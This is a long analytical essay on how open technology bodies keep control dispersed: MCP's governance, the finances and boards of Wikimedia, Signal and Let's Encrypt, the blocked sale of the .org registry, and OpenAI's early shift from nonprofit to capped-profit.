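AI companies have been more willing to share the standards that connect their products than the products themselves. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way for AI systems to use outside tools and data. If a company writes one MCP connector for its calendar, assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all use it. Without a common protocol, the company might have to write a separate connector for each assistant, and it probably wouldn't write any for small AI developers.

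On December 9, 2025, the Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation to look after MCP and two other projects. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed goose, an open-source agent. Anthropic can no longer close MCP or change its license to disadvantage a competitor, and the protocol's existing maintainers still make the technical decisions.

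Like its parent, the Linux Foundation, the new Agentic AI Foundation sells seats. According to its *Members* page, a Platinum member that already belongs to the Linux Foundation pays $350,000 a year for a guaranteed place on the governing board, which influences strategy, the budget and the approval of new projects. All eight Platinum places are taken. The founding holders were Amazon, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay $200,000 to compete for a shared seat, while universities and other nonprofits can join free but cannot vote.

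This arrangement offers better protection than leaving MCP with Anthropic, because competitors now share its ownership and anyone can still use or fork the published code. But a fork would have little value if the main AI companies refused to support it, as with web standards that the main browsers ignore. The arrangement also leaves the most capable models under their developers' separate control. Zemlin acknowledged in the Linux Foundation's 2025 report that there was still no "Linux" of AI models to compete with the large proprietary systems.

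## Wikimedia, Signal and Let's Encrypt, 2001 to 2026

Three charities run technology on a very large scale without investors or dependence on any single corporate customer. The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia, the Signal Technology Foundation runs the encrypted messaging app Signal, and the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), which Mozilla helped found, runs the free certificate service Let's Encrypt. Preventing concentrated power was at most a secondary purpose for each of them, so their record is better evidence about staying nonprofit than about dispersing control.

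### Wikipedia's volunteers and advertising

Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started Wikipedia in 2001 at Bomis, Wales's internet company. Bomis owned the servers, Wales owned the domain names, and Sanger organized the project for a salary. Volunteers wrote the articles under a copyleft license, so anyone could copy them.

In February 2002 Sanger told the volunteers that Bomis might start selling advertisements on Wikipedia within months, and that the revenue might let him return to his old job. The Spanish Wikipedia's contributors, 20 to 25 of whom worked on it daily, left and started a fork called Enciclopedia Libre. Their unofficial leader, Edgar Enyedy, said in the interview *‘Good luck with your WikiPAIDia’* (Enyedy and Tkacz, 2011) that advertising was only the last of several grievances. He had also asked Wales for a nonprofit domain name, a foundation, access to the Spanish server and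 an up-to-date copy of the database.

The license allowed the Spanish volunteers to take their articles elsewhere, but Bomis had not kept the downloadable database current, so they had to copy the articles one at a time to a server at the University of Seville. The Spanish Wikipedia stalled for at least a year and then overtook their fork, Enciclopedia Libre. By 2011, the Spanish Wikipedia had almost 700,000 articles and the fork had about 45,000.

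After the fork, Wikipedia ruled out advertising and moved to a .org address, and in 2003 Wales set up the Wikimedia Foundation. The participants disagree about whether the fork caused any of this. Enyedy believes it did. Wales told Wired UK that the fork changed nothing and that he had refused advertising when Sanger wanted it, according to *In the news* (2011), an article in The Signpost, the Wikipedia volunteers' newspaper. Sanger replied that Wales had long favored advertising, but he agreed that the fork may have been the deciding factor against it. Sanger's concession carries some weight because he disliked the rebels and had no reason to give them credit.

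Wikimedia's stated mission is to help people create educational content under free licenses and to spread it around the world. The license prevents anyone, including the Wikimedia Foundation, from owning Wikipedia, but it also lets the powerful copy and change it. Elon Musk's company xAI used many Wikipedia articles in Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia it launched in 2025, and forks in Russia and China follow their governments' rules.

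### Small donations and large reserves

The Foundation received $185.4 million in the year to June 2024, according to Impala's *Wikimedia Foundation Inc*, a summary of its tax filings. Contributions made up 94 percent of this, mostly in small gifts from readers, so no single donor could do much damage by leaving. Investments made up about 4 percent. Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might* reports that revenue rose by $20 million the following year.

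A separate charity, the Wikimedia Endowment, invests donations so that the returns can support Wikipedia if other income falls. Donors gave it $11.9 million in 2024–25.

Critics have long objected that the fundraising banners on Wikipedia make the Foundation sound poor. In late 2022, volunteers on the English Wikipedia rejected the wording planned for that year's campaign, and the Foundation rewrote it. In December 2026, an appeal to British readers revived the complaint and drew a backlash over the Foundation's $328 million in reserves, according to International Business Times UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026). The Foundation replied that it needs continuing support for infrastructure, security and the growing traffic from automated programs.

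The Wikimedia Foundation had net assets of $271.6 million in June 2024, about 18 months of spending, while Mozilla had saved about two and a half years' worth. Reserves of this size are easy to defend because they help a nonprofit refuse a funder's conditions.

Critics have a better case about spending. The Foundation spent $178.6 million in 2023–24, with 57 percent going to salaries and benefits, 15 percent to grants, and only 5 percent to offices and information technology combined. The 5 percent understates what Wikipedia costs, because some of the salaries pay for engineers who keep the site running, but the Foundation clearly does much more than host an encyclopedia. Enyedy complained in 2011 that volunteers' free work had produced "a large, money-centred organisation". Michels's theory, in which paid officials come to protect the organization for its own sake, fits this complaint better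 than resource dependence does.

Volunteers have some power over those officials. Since 2020, the bylaws have allowed up to 16 trustees, half of them selected by volunteers and affiliated groups. But the board makes the final appointments. In 2015 it removed James Heilman, whom volunteers had elected that year. They elected him again in 2017. In 2025 the board struck two candidates from the ballot, which started a dispute (The Signpost, 2025).

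### Selling access to AI companies

Small donations depend on people visiting Wikipedia, and fewer people visit when a search engine or chatbot answers their questions from Wikipedia's text. The companies behind these products also run programs that copy the site, which adds to the Wikimedia Foundation's costs.

The Foundation's answer is Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service that delivers the same free text through a fast, reliable feed. TechInformed's *Wikimedia Enterprise brings Amazon, Meta and Microsoft into paid Wikipedia data access* contrasts this access by contract with ad hoc scraping, or copying pages from the public site. Google signed up in 2022. In January 2026 the Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers, along with smaller companies such as Ecosia, Pleias and ProRata, according to MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta,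 Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines*. The Foundation later added Firecrawl and Aligned AI. It has not disclosed what each customer pays.

These companies do not yet have much financial influence. In 2023–24, all income apart from donations, fundraising events and investments came to roughly $4 million, about 2 percent of revenue. Wikimedia Enterprise says the Foundation will always focus on individual donations, and that its contracts have reduced the burden of scraping. By July 2026 the Foundation was also slowing some scrapers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), a New York Times article.

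Selling a better feed fits the mission as long as the free copy stays current and complete. If the Foundation let the free copy fall behind, as Bomis did in 2002, the largest AI companies would gain an advantage over anyone who could not pay, and the license would not prevent it.

### Signal and its benefactor

Signal's mission is to protect free expression and enable secure communication through open-source privacy technology. Secure communication works against one kind of concentrated power, because a company that cannot read messages cannot exploit them or hand them to a government. But Signal did not try to disperse control of messaging, because its founder, Moxie Marlinspike, thought a system of many independent servers, like email, would improve too slowly. Anyone can copy Signal's code, but a fork with its own servers would start without Signal's users.

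Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, left its owner, Facebook, over its use of customer data and targeted advertising. In February 2018 he put $50 million of his own money into starting the Signal Technology Foundation, and he soon lent it more. ProPublica's *Signal Technology Foundation*, which collects the charity's tax filings, lists liabilities of $105 million at the end of 2018, nearly all of them a loan from Acton.

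Later filings value the loan at much less, $33.8 million at the end of 2024 according to Siviq, another site that publishes nonprofits' tax data. The loan carries no interest, and Signal has 50 years to repay it, as a participant in the online discussion *Where is this thread supposed to be going?* pointed out. The accounts therefore show only the present value of a distant repayment, and the lower figure does not mean that Signal repaid the difference. The present value rose by about 2.7 percent in 2024, and at that rate it would return to $105 million in 2068.

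Signal published an unusually detailed account of its costs in November 2023. Signal estimated that infrastructure cost about $14 million a year and expected its total costs to reach about $50 million a year by 2025. In 2024 it spent $38.0 million, including $19.6 million on staff and $11.6 million on hosting and user registration. At least $5.7 million went to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud computing. Another $4.1 million went to two companies that verify phone numbers when people sign up.

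Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, received about $795,000 in pay and benefits in 2024. Some users object to Signal's salaries, but her compensation was 2 percent of spending, and cutting it would barely reduce the deficit. Signal's income that year was $29.4 million, including $21.8 million in gifts and $6.4 million in licensing fees. Licensing fees had been $10.3 million in 2023.

From 2018 to 2024, Signal spent about $38 million more than it received, and Acton's loan covered the gap. At the end of 2024, Signal had $27 million in cash and investments, enough to cover about three more deficits the size of 2024's.

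Acton also controls the charity. As its only member, he alone elects the directors, and he can remove them at will and vote on changes to the charter. The directors include Whittaker and Katherine Maher, who formerly ran the Wikimedia Foundation. The usual legal limits on charities apply to Acton, and nothing suggests that he has used his position against Signal's mission. But Signal's users have no say in who succeeds him, and a new member with other views could replace the whole board.

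### Let's Encrypt and the automatic certificate

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that helps prove the browser has reached the right site and lets the two set up an encrypted connection. Before Let's Encrypt, site owners typically bought certificates from a company called a certificate authority and installed them by hand, and many owners of small sites went without. Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate in September 2015, when browsers loaded 39 percent of pages over encrypted connections. The figure is now above 95 percent in many parts of the world, according to ISRG (2025), which acknowledges that others contributed to the increase.

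ISRG's mission is to reduce the financial, technological and educational barriers to secure communication. It weakened the hold of companies that sold certificates, but did so to spread encryption.

Automation kept costs low. A program on the website's server asks for a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a test that only someone who controls the site can pass, such as placing a particular file on it. Let's Encrypt checks the result and issues the certificate, and the program renews it before it expires, all without human help. The IETF published the rules for this exchange, called ACME, as an open standard (RFC 8555), so other certificate authorities can offer the same service.

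ISRG spent $3.0 million in 2018, according to ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group*. That September, Let's Encrypt began issuing a million certificates a day, according to a staff retrospective quoted in *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates*. At that rate, each certificate cost about 0.8 cents. ISRG spent $7.9 million in 2024, and by late 2025 Let's Encrypt was often issuing more than eight million certificates a day. Dividing the 2024 spending by the late 2025 rate gives less than 0.3 cents per certificate. Let's Encrypt's own cost per certificate is lower still, because it accounted for only about half of ISRG's spending in 2025.

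Cost per site is more informative than cost per certificate, because each site needs several certificates a year. ISRG served 492 million websites at the start of its 2025 reporting year, so its 2024 budget came to about 1.6 cents per site.

Corporate sponsors provided 40 percent of ISRG's income in the first ten months of 2025, grants 24 percent and other contributions 23 percent. ISRG's ten directors include employees of Amazon, Cisco, OVHcloud and Mozilla, as well as academics and civil liberties advocates. ISRG has also received €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. The budget is small enough for a few large gifts to matter. In 2023 income fell by more than a third, and ISRG covered a $2.7 million deficit from its reserves, which shrank from $5.9 million to $3.4 million. Income recovered to $9.6 million in 2024.

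ISRG has stayed close to its purpose. Until 2025, browsers sent Let's Encrypt more than four billion requests a day to check whether certificates were still valid, and each request revealed which site someone was visiting. Let's Encrypt did not keep that information, and in August 2025 it shut down the checking service so that nobody could force it to keep such records. It also deleted millions of subscribers' email addresses.

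### A new concentration

Let's Encrypt now has a larger market share than any company it competes with. In September 2026, 67.5 percent of websites used it, compared with 21.8 percent for GlobalSign and 4.9 percent for Sectigo (W3Techs, 2026). Other measures give lower figures. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026) cites a 54.5 percent share of certificates issued in June 2026. The blog Unmitigated Risk ranked Let's Encrypt only third in June 2025, based on the certificates that Firefox users encountered. Many of the sites that use Let's Encrypt get few visitors, as EFF had noticed in the service's early years.

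This share gives ISRG little power over prices, because if it charged a fee, a site could switch to another certificate authority that supports ACME. W3Techs (2026) found that in February 2026, about 4.1 percent of the sites that had recently used Let's Encrypt had switched to a competitor, while 4.3 percent of its current users had come from one. ISRG must also satisfy the browser makers, which decide whose certificates their browsers accept.

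The greater danger is a failure or a court order that affects most of the web at once. In January 2022 a technical error forced Let's Encrypt to revoke about two million certificates. If the service stopped, sites would have to switch to other authorities before their certificates expired. They now have up to 90 days, but Let's Encrypt plans to shorten its standard certificates to 45 days by 2028, under industry rules meant to limit the damage from stolen keys. ACME makes it easy for one site to switch, but other authorities might not have the capacity to take on hundreds of millions of sites within weeks.

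### Whether low cost explains survival

| | Wikimedia Foundation (year to June 2024) | Signal (2024) | ISRG (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $185.4 million | $29.4 million | $9.6 million |
| Spending | $178.6 million | $38.0 million | $7.9 million |
| Net assets | $271.6 million | −$4.7 million | $5.1 million |
| Main support | Readers' donations | Gifts and Acton's loan | Sponsors, grants and gifts |

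Wikimedia, Signal and Let's Encrypt cost little to run for their size because other people supply much of what they would otherwise have to pay for. Volunteers write Wikipedia, website owners run the software that requests certificates from Let's Encrypt, and Signal's users keep their messages on their own phones.

Low capital need appears to explain better than governance why all three remained nonprofit. Their boards differ too much for governance alone to be the reason. Volunteers help choose Wikimedia's board, one man chooses Signal's, and several of ISRG's directors work for technology companies. But none of the three needed to sell shares, and none depended on a competitor as Mozilla depends on Google's search payments.

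Other cases show that low costs made it possible to refuse commercial money but did not guarantee that an organization would. The W3C needed little capital, yet it approved copy protection without the safeguard that the EFF wanted. The WordPress Foundation needed even less and still gave one company the commercial rights to its trademark. Wikipedia was tiny in 2002, when Bomis considered advertising to pay one person's salary.

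Low cost also strengthened the volunteers' position. The Spanish contributors could credibly threaten to leave because they could run an encyclopedia with a university server and their own labor. If it had needed a data center, they would have had the same legal right to leave but no practical way to do so. Low cost and governance worked together, so their effects cannot be fully separated in these cases.

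Of the three nonprofits, Signal comes closest to testing whether such an organization can withstand commercial pressure, because its costs have outgrown its ordinary income. It has so far avoided advertising and investors only because Brian Acton, a wealthy founder, lent it money on terms that no bank would offer. Its governance will matter more if it needs another loan, since Acton would decide both whether to lend and who sits on the board that negotiates with him.

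## The attempted sale of the .org registry, 2019 to 2020

The Internet Society, the charity that houses and helps fund the IETF, has had a steady income since 2003 from the registry for .org domain names, which many charities use. In November 2019 it agreed to sell the registry for about $1.1 billion to a private equity firm, which buys businesses with investors' money and loans and usually resells them later. ICANN refused its consent in April 2020, and the sale collapsed.

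### Who controls .org

Verisign ran .org in 2002, when ICANN held a competition for it and chose the Internet Society's proposal. The Society set up a Pennsylvania nonprofit, Public Interest Registry (PIR), which holds the .org contract with ICANN. PIR charges registrars a yearly wholesale price for each .org name. That price stayed at $9.93 from 2016 to 2026, according to Domain Name Wire's *Org prices to increase on June 1* (2026).

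The Internet Society controls Public Interest Registry (PIR). Under the articles of incorporation that PIR publishes, the Society is its only member, so it elects the directors, can remove them at any time and can amend the articles. PIR also needs the Society's written approval to change its bylaws or its contract with ICANN. The articles name support for the Society's programs as one of PIR's purposes. People and organizations that hold .org names have an advisory council but no vote.

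In 2018 PIR took in nearly $95 million and paid over $48 million of it to the Internet Society, according to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020). The payment rose to $67.5 million in 2019, Domain Name Wire reports. PIR's surplus had grown because, after inviting competing bids, it cut what it paid Afilias, the company that operated its database, from $37.8 million in 2017 to $18.1 million in 2018. PIR did not lower its price, so the saving went to the Society rather than to .org's users.

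PIR provided $58.0 million of the Internet Society's $66.2 million in revenue in 2025, or 88 percent, before investment gains (Internet Society, 2026). The Society committed $7.3 million to the IETF that year, so .org fees also help pay for internet standards.

### From price caps to a refusal

Until mid-2019, PIR's contract allowed it to raise the price of .org domains by up to 10 percent a year. ICANN then renewed the contract without a price cap, over objections from charities and religious organizations, as CircleID's *The .Org Price Caps Removed Under New Agreement With ICANN* (2019) reports. More than 3,000 public comments opposed the change and only six individuals supported it, according to a letter from California's attorney general that IP Twins (2020) quotes. PIR replied in *An Open Letter to the .ORG Community* that it was adopting the standard contract for more than 1,200 other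 domain endings, and that it had not raised its price for three years and had no specific plans to do so.

On November 13, 2019, the Internet Society and PIR announced that PIR would be sold to Ethos Capital, a newly formed firm, for $1.135 billion and become a for-profit company. Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, took part in the buyout, and Techdirt's *ICANN Board Blocks The Sale Of The .Org Registry* mentions that other former ICANN executives were involved. A registry without price caps is worth more to a buyer, so the order of events and the buyers' connections made many people suspicious, but they do not establish that anyone planned the removal of the caps and the sale together.

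The Internet Commerce Association complained to ICANN within two days. EFF campaigned against the sale alongside the National Council of Nonprofits, the digital rights group Access Now and many others. In January 2020 protesters outside ICANN's Los Angeles offices handed its board a petition.

PIR's contract required ICANN's written consent to any change of control, and ICANN could not withhold that consent unreasonably. On January 23, ICANN received a subpoena about the sale from California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra. He had authority over ICANN because it is a California nonprofit, as ICANN (2020) acknowledged when it announced his inquiry. *As ICANN meets to decide .org's fate* (Murphy, 2020) reports that on April 15, a day before ICANN's board was due to discuss the sale, Becerra urged it to refuse consent. In his letter, which Gizmodo quotes, he wrote that ICANN had chosen PIR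 for its promise to respond to noncommercial users, and he argued that under Ethos PIR would lose the qualities that had won it the contract.

ICANN postponed its decision and then refused consent on April 30. It announced that the "entire Board" stood by the decision (ICANN), but three directors had voted against it, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN’s .org decision was NOT unanimous, and it was made in secret*. One of them, Avri Doria, argued that approving the sale would have better served the public interest. The preliminary report of the meeting does not record her reasons.

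### What the debt would have cost

Ethos planned to pay part of the price with a $360 million loan that PIR would have to repay. The loan was nearly four times PIR's 2018 revenue. For three possible interest rates, the table shows the interest per name, based on 10.5 million .org names, and how much of the money PIR had been paying to the Internet Society would be left after interest.

| Assumed interest rate | Interest per year | Interest per name | Left from the 2018 payment | Left from the 2019 payment |
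|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $21.6 million | $2.06 | $26.4 million | $45.9 million |
| 8% | $28.8 million | $2.74 | $19.2 million | $38.7 million |
| 10% | $36.0 million | $3.43 | $12.0 million | $31.5 million |

At an interest rate of 8 percent, passing all the interest on to users would have raised the wholesale price by 28 percent, from $9.93 to $12.67. But PIR could have paid the interest without raising its price, because the sale would have ended its payments to the Society.

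The stronger pressure to raise prices would have come from the investors, who had to supply the other $775 million. If they had wanted a return of 10 percent a year, or $77.5 million, PIR would have been $38.8 million short, assuming 8 percent interest on the loan and a surplus like that of 2019. To cover the gap, PIR would have had to charge another $3.70 per name, a 37 percent increase, before any taxes or repayment of the loan. The investors could have waited for a profitable resale instead, but the resale price would also have depended on what the registry could earn.

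Packet Clearing House, one of PIR's subcontractors, similarly told ICANN in December 2019 that Ethos could profit only by raising prices significantly, and that otherwise .org sites would be down for more than three days a year (Murphy, 2019, *Warning (or threat?) prices must go up*). The downtime estimate assumes that Ethos would have cut technical spending severely, which would also have damaged the business it was buying.

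### The Internet Society's case

The day after the refusal, the Society's chief executive at the time explained in a post why it had accepted the offer (Sullivan (2020), in *Our Work to Make the Internet for Everyone Marches On*). Sullivan wrote that the trustees had a duty to consider such a large offer, and that they accepted it unanimously because they thought it would benefit the Society, PIR and .org's users. Sullivan also argued that a long public consultation would have harmed PIR by leaving its future uncertain.

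The financial argument for the sale was sound, because the sale would have replaced one source of income with an endowment that did not depend on the market for domain names. The Society would have escaped what Pfeffer and Salancik call resource dependence. Withdrawing 5 percent of $1.135 billion each year would have given it about $57 million, more than PIR paid it in 2018 and less than in 2019.

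Sullivan also accused ICANN of acting as a regulator, a role nobody had intended for it, and of giving in to political pressure. ICANN had approved similar changes of control quickly. CircleID reports that Ethos called the refusal a "dangerous precedent" that made ICANN's contracts less predictable. For-profit companies run many other domain endings, including .com, and ICANN said it was not judging them. It refused the sale partly because .org was different, although less than a year earlier it had removed the price caps partly to treat .org like other endings.

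### The opponents' case

EFF's main worry was censorship. A registry can suspend a domain name, which takes down its website and email, and nonprofits often criticize governments and companies powerful enough to demand a suspension. EFF doubted that a profit-seeking owner would resist such demands, and feared that it would sell favorable treatment to businesses that wanted critics silenced. EFF also expected higher prices and worse service.

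Opponents objected to the secrecy as well. Marc Rotenberg, a former chair of PIR's board, called it "a failure of process", according to EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020). PIR gave ICANN only broad ranges for the investors' stakes and little information about some of the investors. Ethos said it expected to keep the registry for ten years but made no enforceable promise to do so.

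ICANN's board added that the loan would benefit the Society and the investors rather than PIR or .org's users. It saw no evidence that PIR had to become a for-profit company to carry out the new business plans Ethos described. The endowment would have helped the Society, but not organizations such as food banks that had to renew their .org names.

The opponents had the better argument about ICANN's role. ICANN said the contract allowed it to weigh all the circumstances, including the public interest. Its right to approve a new owner would mean little if it could not consider who the owner was and how the owner would make money. The complaint that ICANN was inconsistent is harder to answer, because ICANN had given up the price limits that would have made a sale less dangerous.

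### Whether Ethos's promises would have bound it

In February 2020 Ethos and PIR offered to add commitments to PIR's contract, which ICANN could then enforce. One capped the price each year until June 2027, two years before the contract was due to end. Ethos described the cap as an average increase of 10 percent a year. At that rate, the price could have reached $13.22 after three increases, enough to pass on all the interest in the 8 percent example, and $14.54 after four, enough to give the investors the return assumed above. The cap would have prevented a sudden doubling of the price but allowed the increases that the purchase was likely to encourage.

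Ethos also proposed a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to PIR's policies on censorship and on the use of customers' data. The council would have had no power over prices, debt, payments to investors or a resale. PIR's board would have approved its members, so ICANN doubted that they would be independent. After ICANN raised concerns, PIR offered to let the council help enforce the policies too. Nonprofit advocates still called it a hollow gesture, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Internet Regulator Blocks Sale of Dot-Org Domain to Private-Equity Firm* (2020).

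The commitments could also have changed later. PIR promised only that any revision would go through ICANN's public comment process. ICANN had used that process when it removed the price caps despite more than 3,000 objections.

Customers had one protection that did not depend on Ethos's goodwill. PIR must give six months' notice of a price increase, and customers can renew a name for up to ten years at the old price. This helps organizations that hear about the increase and can pay in advance.

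### What stopped the sale

PIR's charter did little to prevent the sale. It forbids paying surplus funds to private persons, even after a sale, but the Internet Society is a charity and could lawfully take the money. PIR's conversion into a company still needed approval from a Pennsylvania court, and the state's attorney general had not finished reviewing it when ICANN decided.

The sale failed because ICANN had a contractual right to refuse, a public official could put pressure on ICANN, and .org's users had organized. Domain Name Wire wrote that ICANN was likely to approve the sale until California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, sent a letter opposing it. An earlier article there said that an unsatisfied attorney general might take action against ICANN beyond this deal. ICANN's board said that Becerra's letter supported its decision but did not determine it. Nobody outside the board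 can tell how it would have voted without the letter, but Becerra's support made refusal safer.

The dispute over price caps is a rough comparison, since it involved the same registry, ICANN and many of the same users. The users lost that dispute. When they opposed the sale, they also had a regulator's support, although the larger sum and the for-profit buyer strengthened their case. ICANN also had little money to lose by refusing the sale. PIR paid it $3.1 million in fees in 2024, according to Public Interest Registry's *Form 990* (2025), about a twelfth of what Verisign paid in .com fees.

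ICANN's right to withhold consent applies when control of the registry changes. It does not let ICANN set prices or direct how the Society spends the surplus. EFF wanted ICANN to choose a new operator for .org through an open consultation. But in *Continued Stability for .ORG*, PIR's chief executive, Nevett, said that the contract made this impossible because the sale had never gone through, and that PIR would not challenge ICANN's refusal to consent.

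### .org since 2020

The Internet Society still owns PIR. In May 2020, the Society said that PIR was not for sale "now" and that it would resist any suggestion to sell it. PIR's 2024 tax return shows that the Society still appoints the board and must approve changes to the bylaws and the ICANN contract, so it keeps the powers it had in 2019.

The price caps have not returned. Namecheap, a large registrar, asked a California court to make ICANN negotiate over prices with the registries for .org and .info, but the court refused in mid-2025 (Murphy, 2025, *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps*). PIR raised its price to $11.00 on June 1, 2026, its first increase in ten years. Adjusted for inflation, that is less than the $9.93 it charged in 2016. If Ethos had bought PIR and raised the price by 10 percent every year, the price would now be nearly $20.

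A nonprofit owner has kept .org's price stable but has not brought it close to cost. When PIR's increase took effect, Verisign charged 74 cents less for a .com name than PIR charged for a .org name. The difference has been three cents since Verisign's own increase in November 2026. PIR gives almost 60 percent of its revenue from each registration to the Society's work, according to Public Interest Registry's *Annual Impact Report 2025*, so charities that buy .org names in effect help fund another charity.

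PIR's grants, most of which go to the Society and its foundation, have fallen. They totaled $69.6 million in 2022, according to Public Interest Registry's *Form 990 (2022)* (2024), and $61.3 million in 2024. PIR gave the Society and its foundation $61 million in 2025. The Society therefore still bears the risk that it wanted to shed by selling PIR, and another sale would again need ICANN's consent.

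## OpenAI, 2015 to 2023: from open nonprofit to capped profit

Running the .org registry takes a database, a small staff and a contract, so a charity can afford to keep it. OpenAI's founders first planned to raise $100 million, but within about two years concluded that their mission would take billions of dollars. That gap led to most of the later changes in OpenAI's structure.

### The emails about Google

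On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had owned DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, since 2014. Altman suggested that the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from filings in Musk's later lawsuit.

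A fuller compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, includes the plan that Altman sent a month later. He wanted to use general AI for "individual empowerment" and thought this distributed version of the future was the safest. A foundation would own the technology. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide how to use it when the best use was not obvious. Musk agreed to all of it. The plan would have spread the benefits of AI widely but left control with a very small group.

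In December 2015, Musk and Altman each drafted a launch announcement. Musk promised that the power of digital intelligence would not be "overly concentrated", and Altman opposed leaving AI "in the hands of the few". The published text was milder, saying that OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). OpenAI also encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. Its donors had committed $1 billion. Conn (2015) copied the announcement that day in *OpenAI Announced*, where the wording is "as is possible safely". OpenAI's current page omits "safely", although the word would support its later defense of secrecy.

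Musk wrote in April 2016 that AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why the founders had created OpenAI.

### Who wanted control in 2017

Donors gave much less than $1 billion. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, asked to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. He thought the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion.

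Musk and the other founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who would run it. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, reported that Musk would not negotiate on his demand for 50 to 60 percent of the shares. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to appoint four directors, while the common stockholders would appoint three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. He expected his influence to fall to 25 percent on a board of 16. His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose on September 15.

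*How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that the other founders offered equal shares, and perhaps more for anyone who put in cash. On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk the email about avoiding an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that he had said he did not want to control AGI, but had shown during the negotiation how much absolute control mattered to him. Musk had argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that this would not restrain him once the company was on track to AGI, because the company would then matter more than any individual.

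In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman questioned Altman's motives for wanting to be chief executive and admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. Musk ended the talks within minutes and refused to give more money unless the others committed to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. He later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. The others declined, and he left the board in February 2018.

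Musk says he supported a for-profit arm, but not one that would overshadow the charity and enrich its leaders. In a filing quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, he accused OpenAI and Microsoft of using his donations to build "a for-profit monopoly". At the 2026 trial, his lawyers produced Brockman's 2017 journal, in which Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

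OpenAI says Musk wanted the same change and left because he could not control the result. In *The truth Elon left out*, the company accused him of taking lines from the journal out of context. Altman testified that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The jury sided with OpenAI.

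The emails support OpenAI's claim that Musk wanted a company and control of it. They also support Musk's suspicion that money influenced the others. But the others gave up their richest backer rather than accept his terms, which is good evidence that they were serious about avoiding one-person control.

Staying a nonprofit would have been difficult. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Zilis's report that Holden Karnofsky, a board member who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was "irked" by the planned change and might find more money if OpenAI dropped it. Altman mentioned $100 million, which was 1 percent of Sutskever's upper estimate for hardware.

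### The Charter's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger, OpenAI said, would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

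The promise addressed the danger of a race in which competitors skip safety work to win. But it could increase the concentration of power, because the leading project would gain OpenAI's staff and lose a competitor. It would also be hard to enforce, because OpenAI would judge whether a competitor shared its values and how close that competitor was to AGI, and it planned to settle the details case by case.

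### How the capped profit worked

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its staff there. The nonprofit ran the partnership as general partner, while investors and employees became limited partners, who shared in the profits but did not run it. According to OpenAI (2019), every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake. This warning appeared in a large purple box on the first page.

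The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated caps separately and expected lower ones in later rounds. Any returns above the caps went to the nonprofit.

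Suppose an investor put in $10 million, as a Y Combinator fund did. The investor would reach the cap after receiving $1 billion in total. If nobody else had a claim ahead of the nonprofit, the investor and the nonprofit would divide payouts as follows.

| Total paid out | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| $400 million | $400 million | $0 |
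| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Any returns above $1 billion would go to the nonprofit. Below that amount, the investor had the same reason as any shareholder to want higher profits, so the cap did little to reduce commercial pressure before OpenAI became enormously successful.

Many others had claims. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* describes a court exhibit that lists Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation at $50 million each, Michigan at $20 million, the Y Combinator fund at $10 million, and a trust of the Google engineer Paul Buchheit at $3 million. At a return of 100 times their investment, these five could receive $13.3 billion. The exhibit gives Michigan's target as $2 billion, which is 100 times what it invested.

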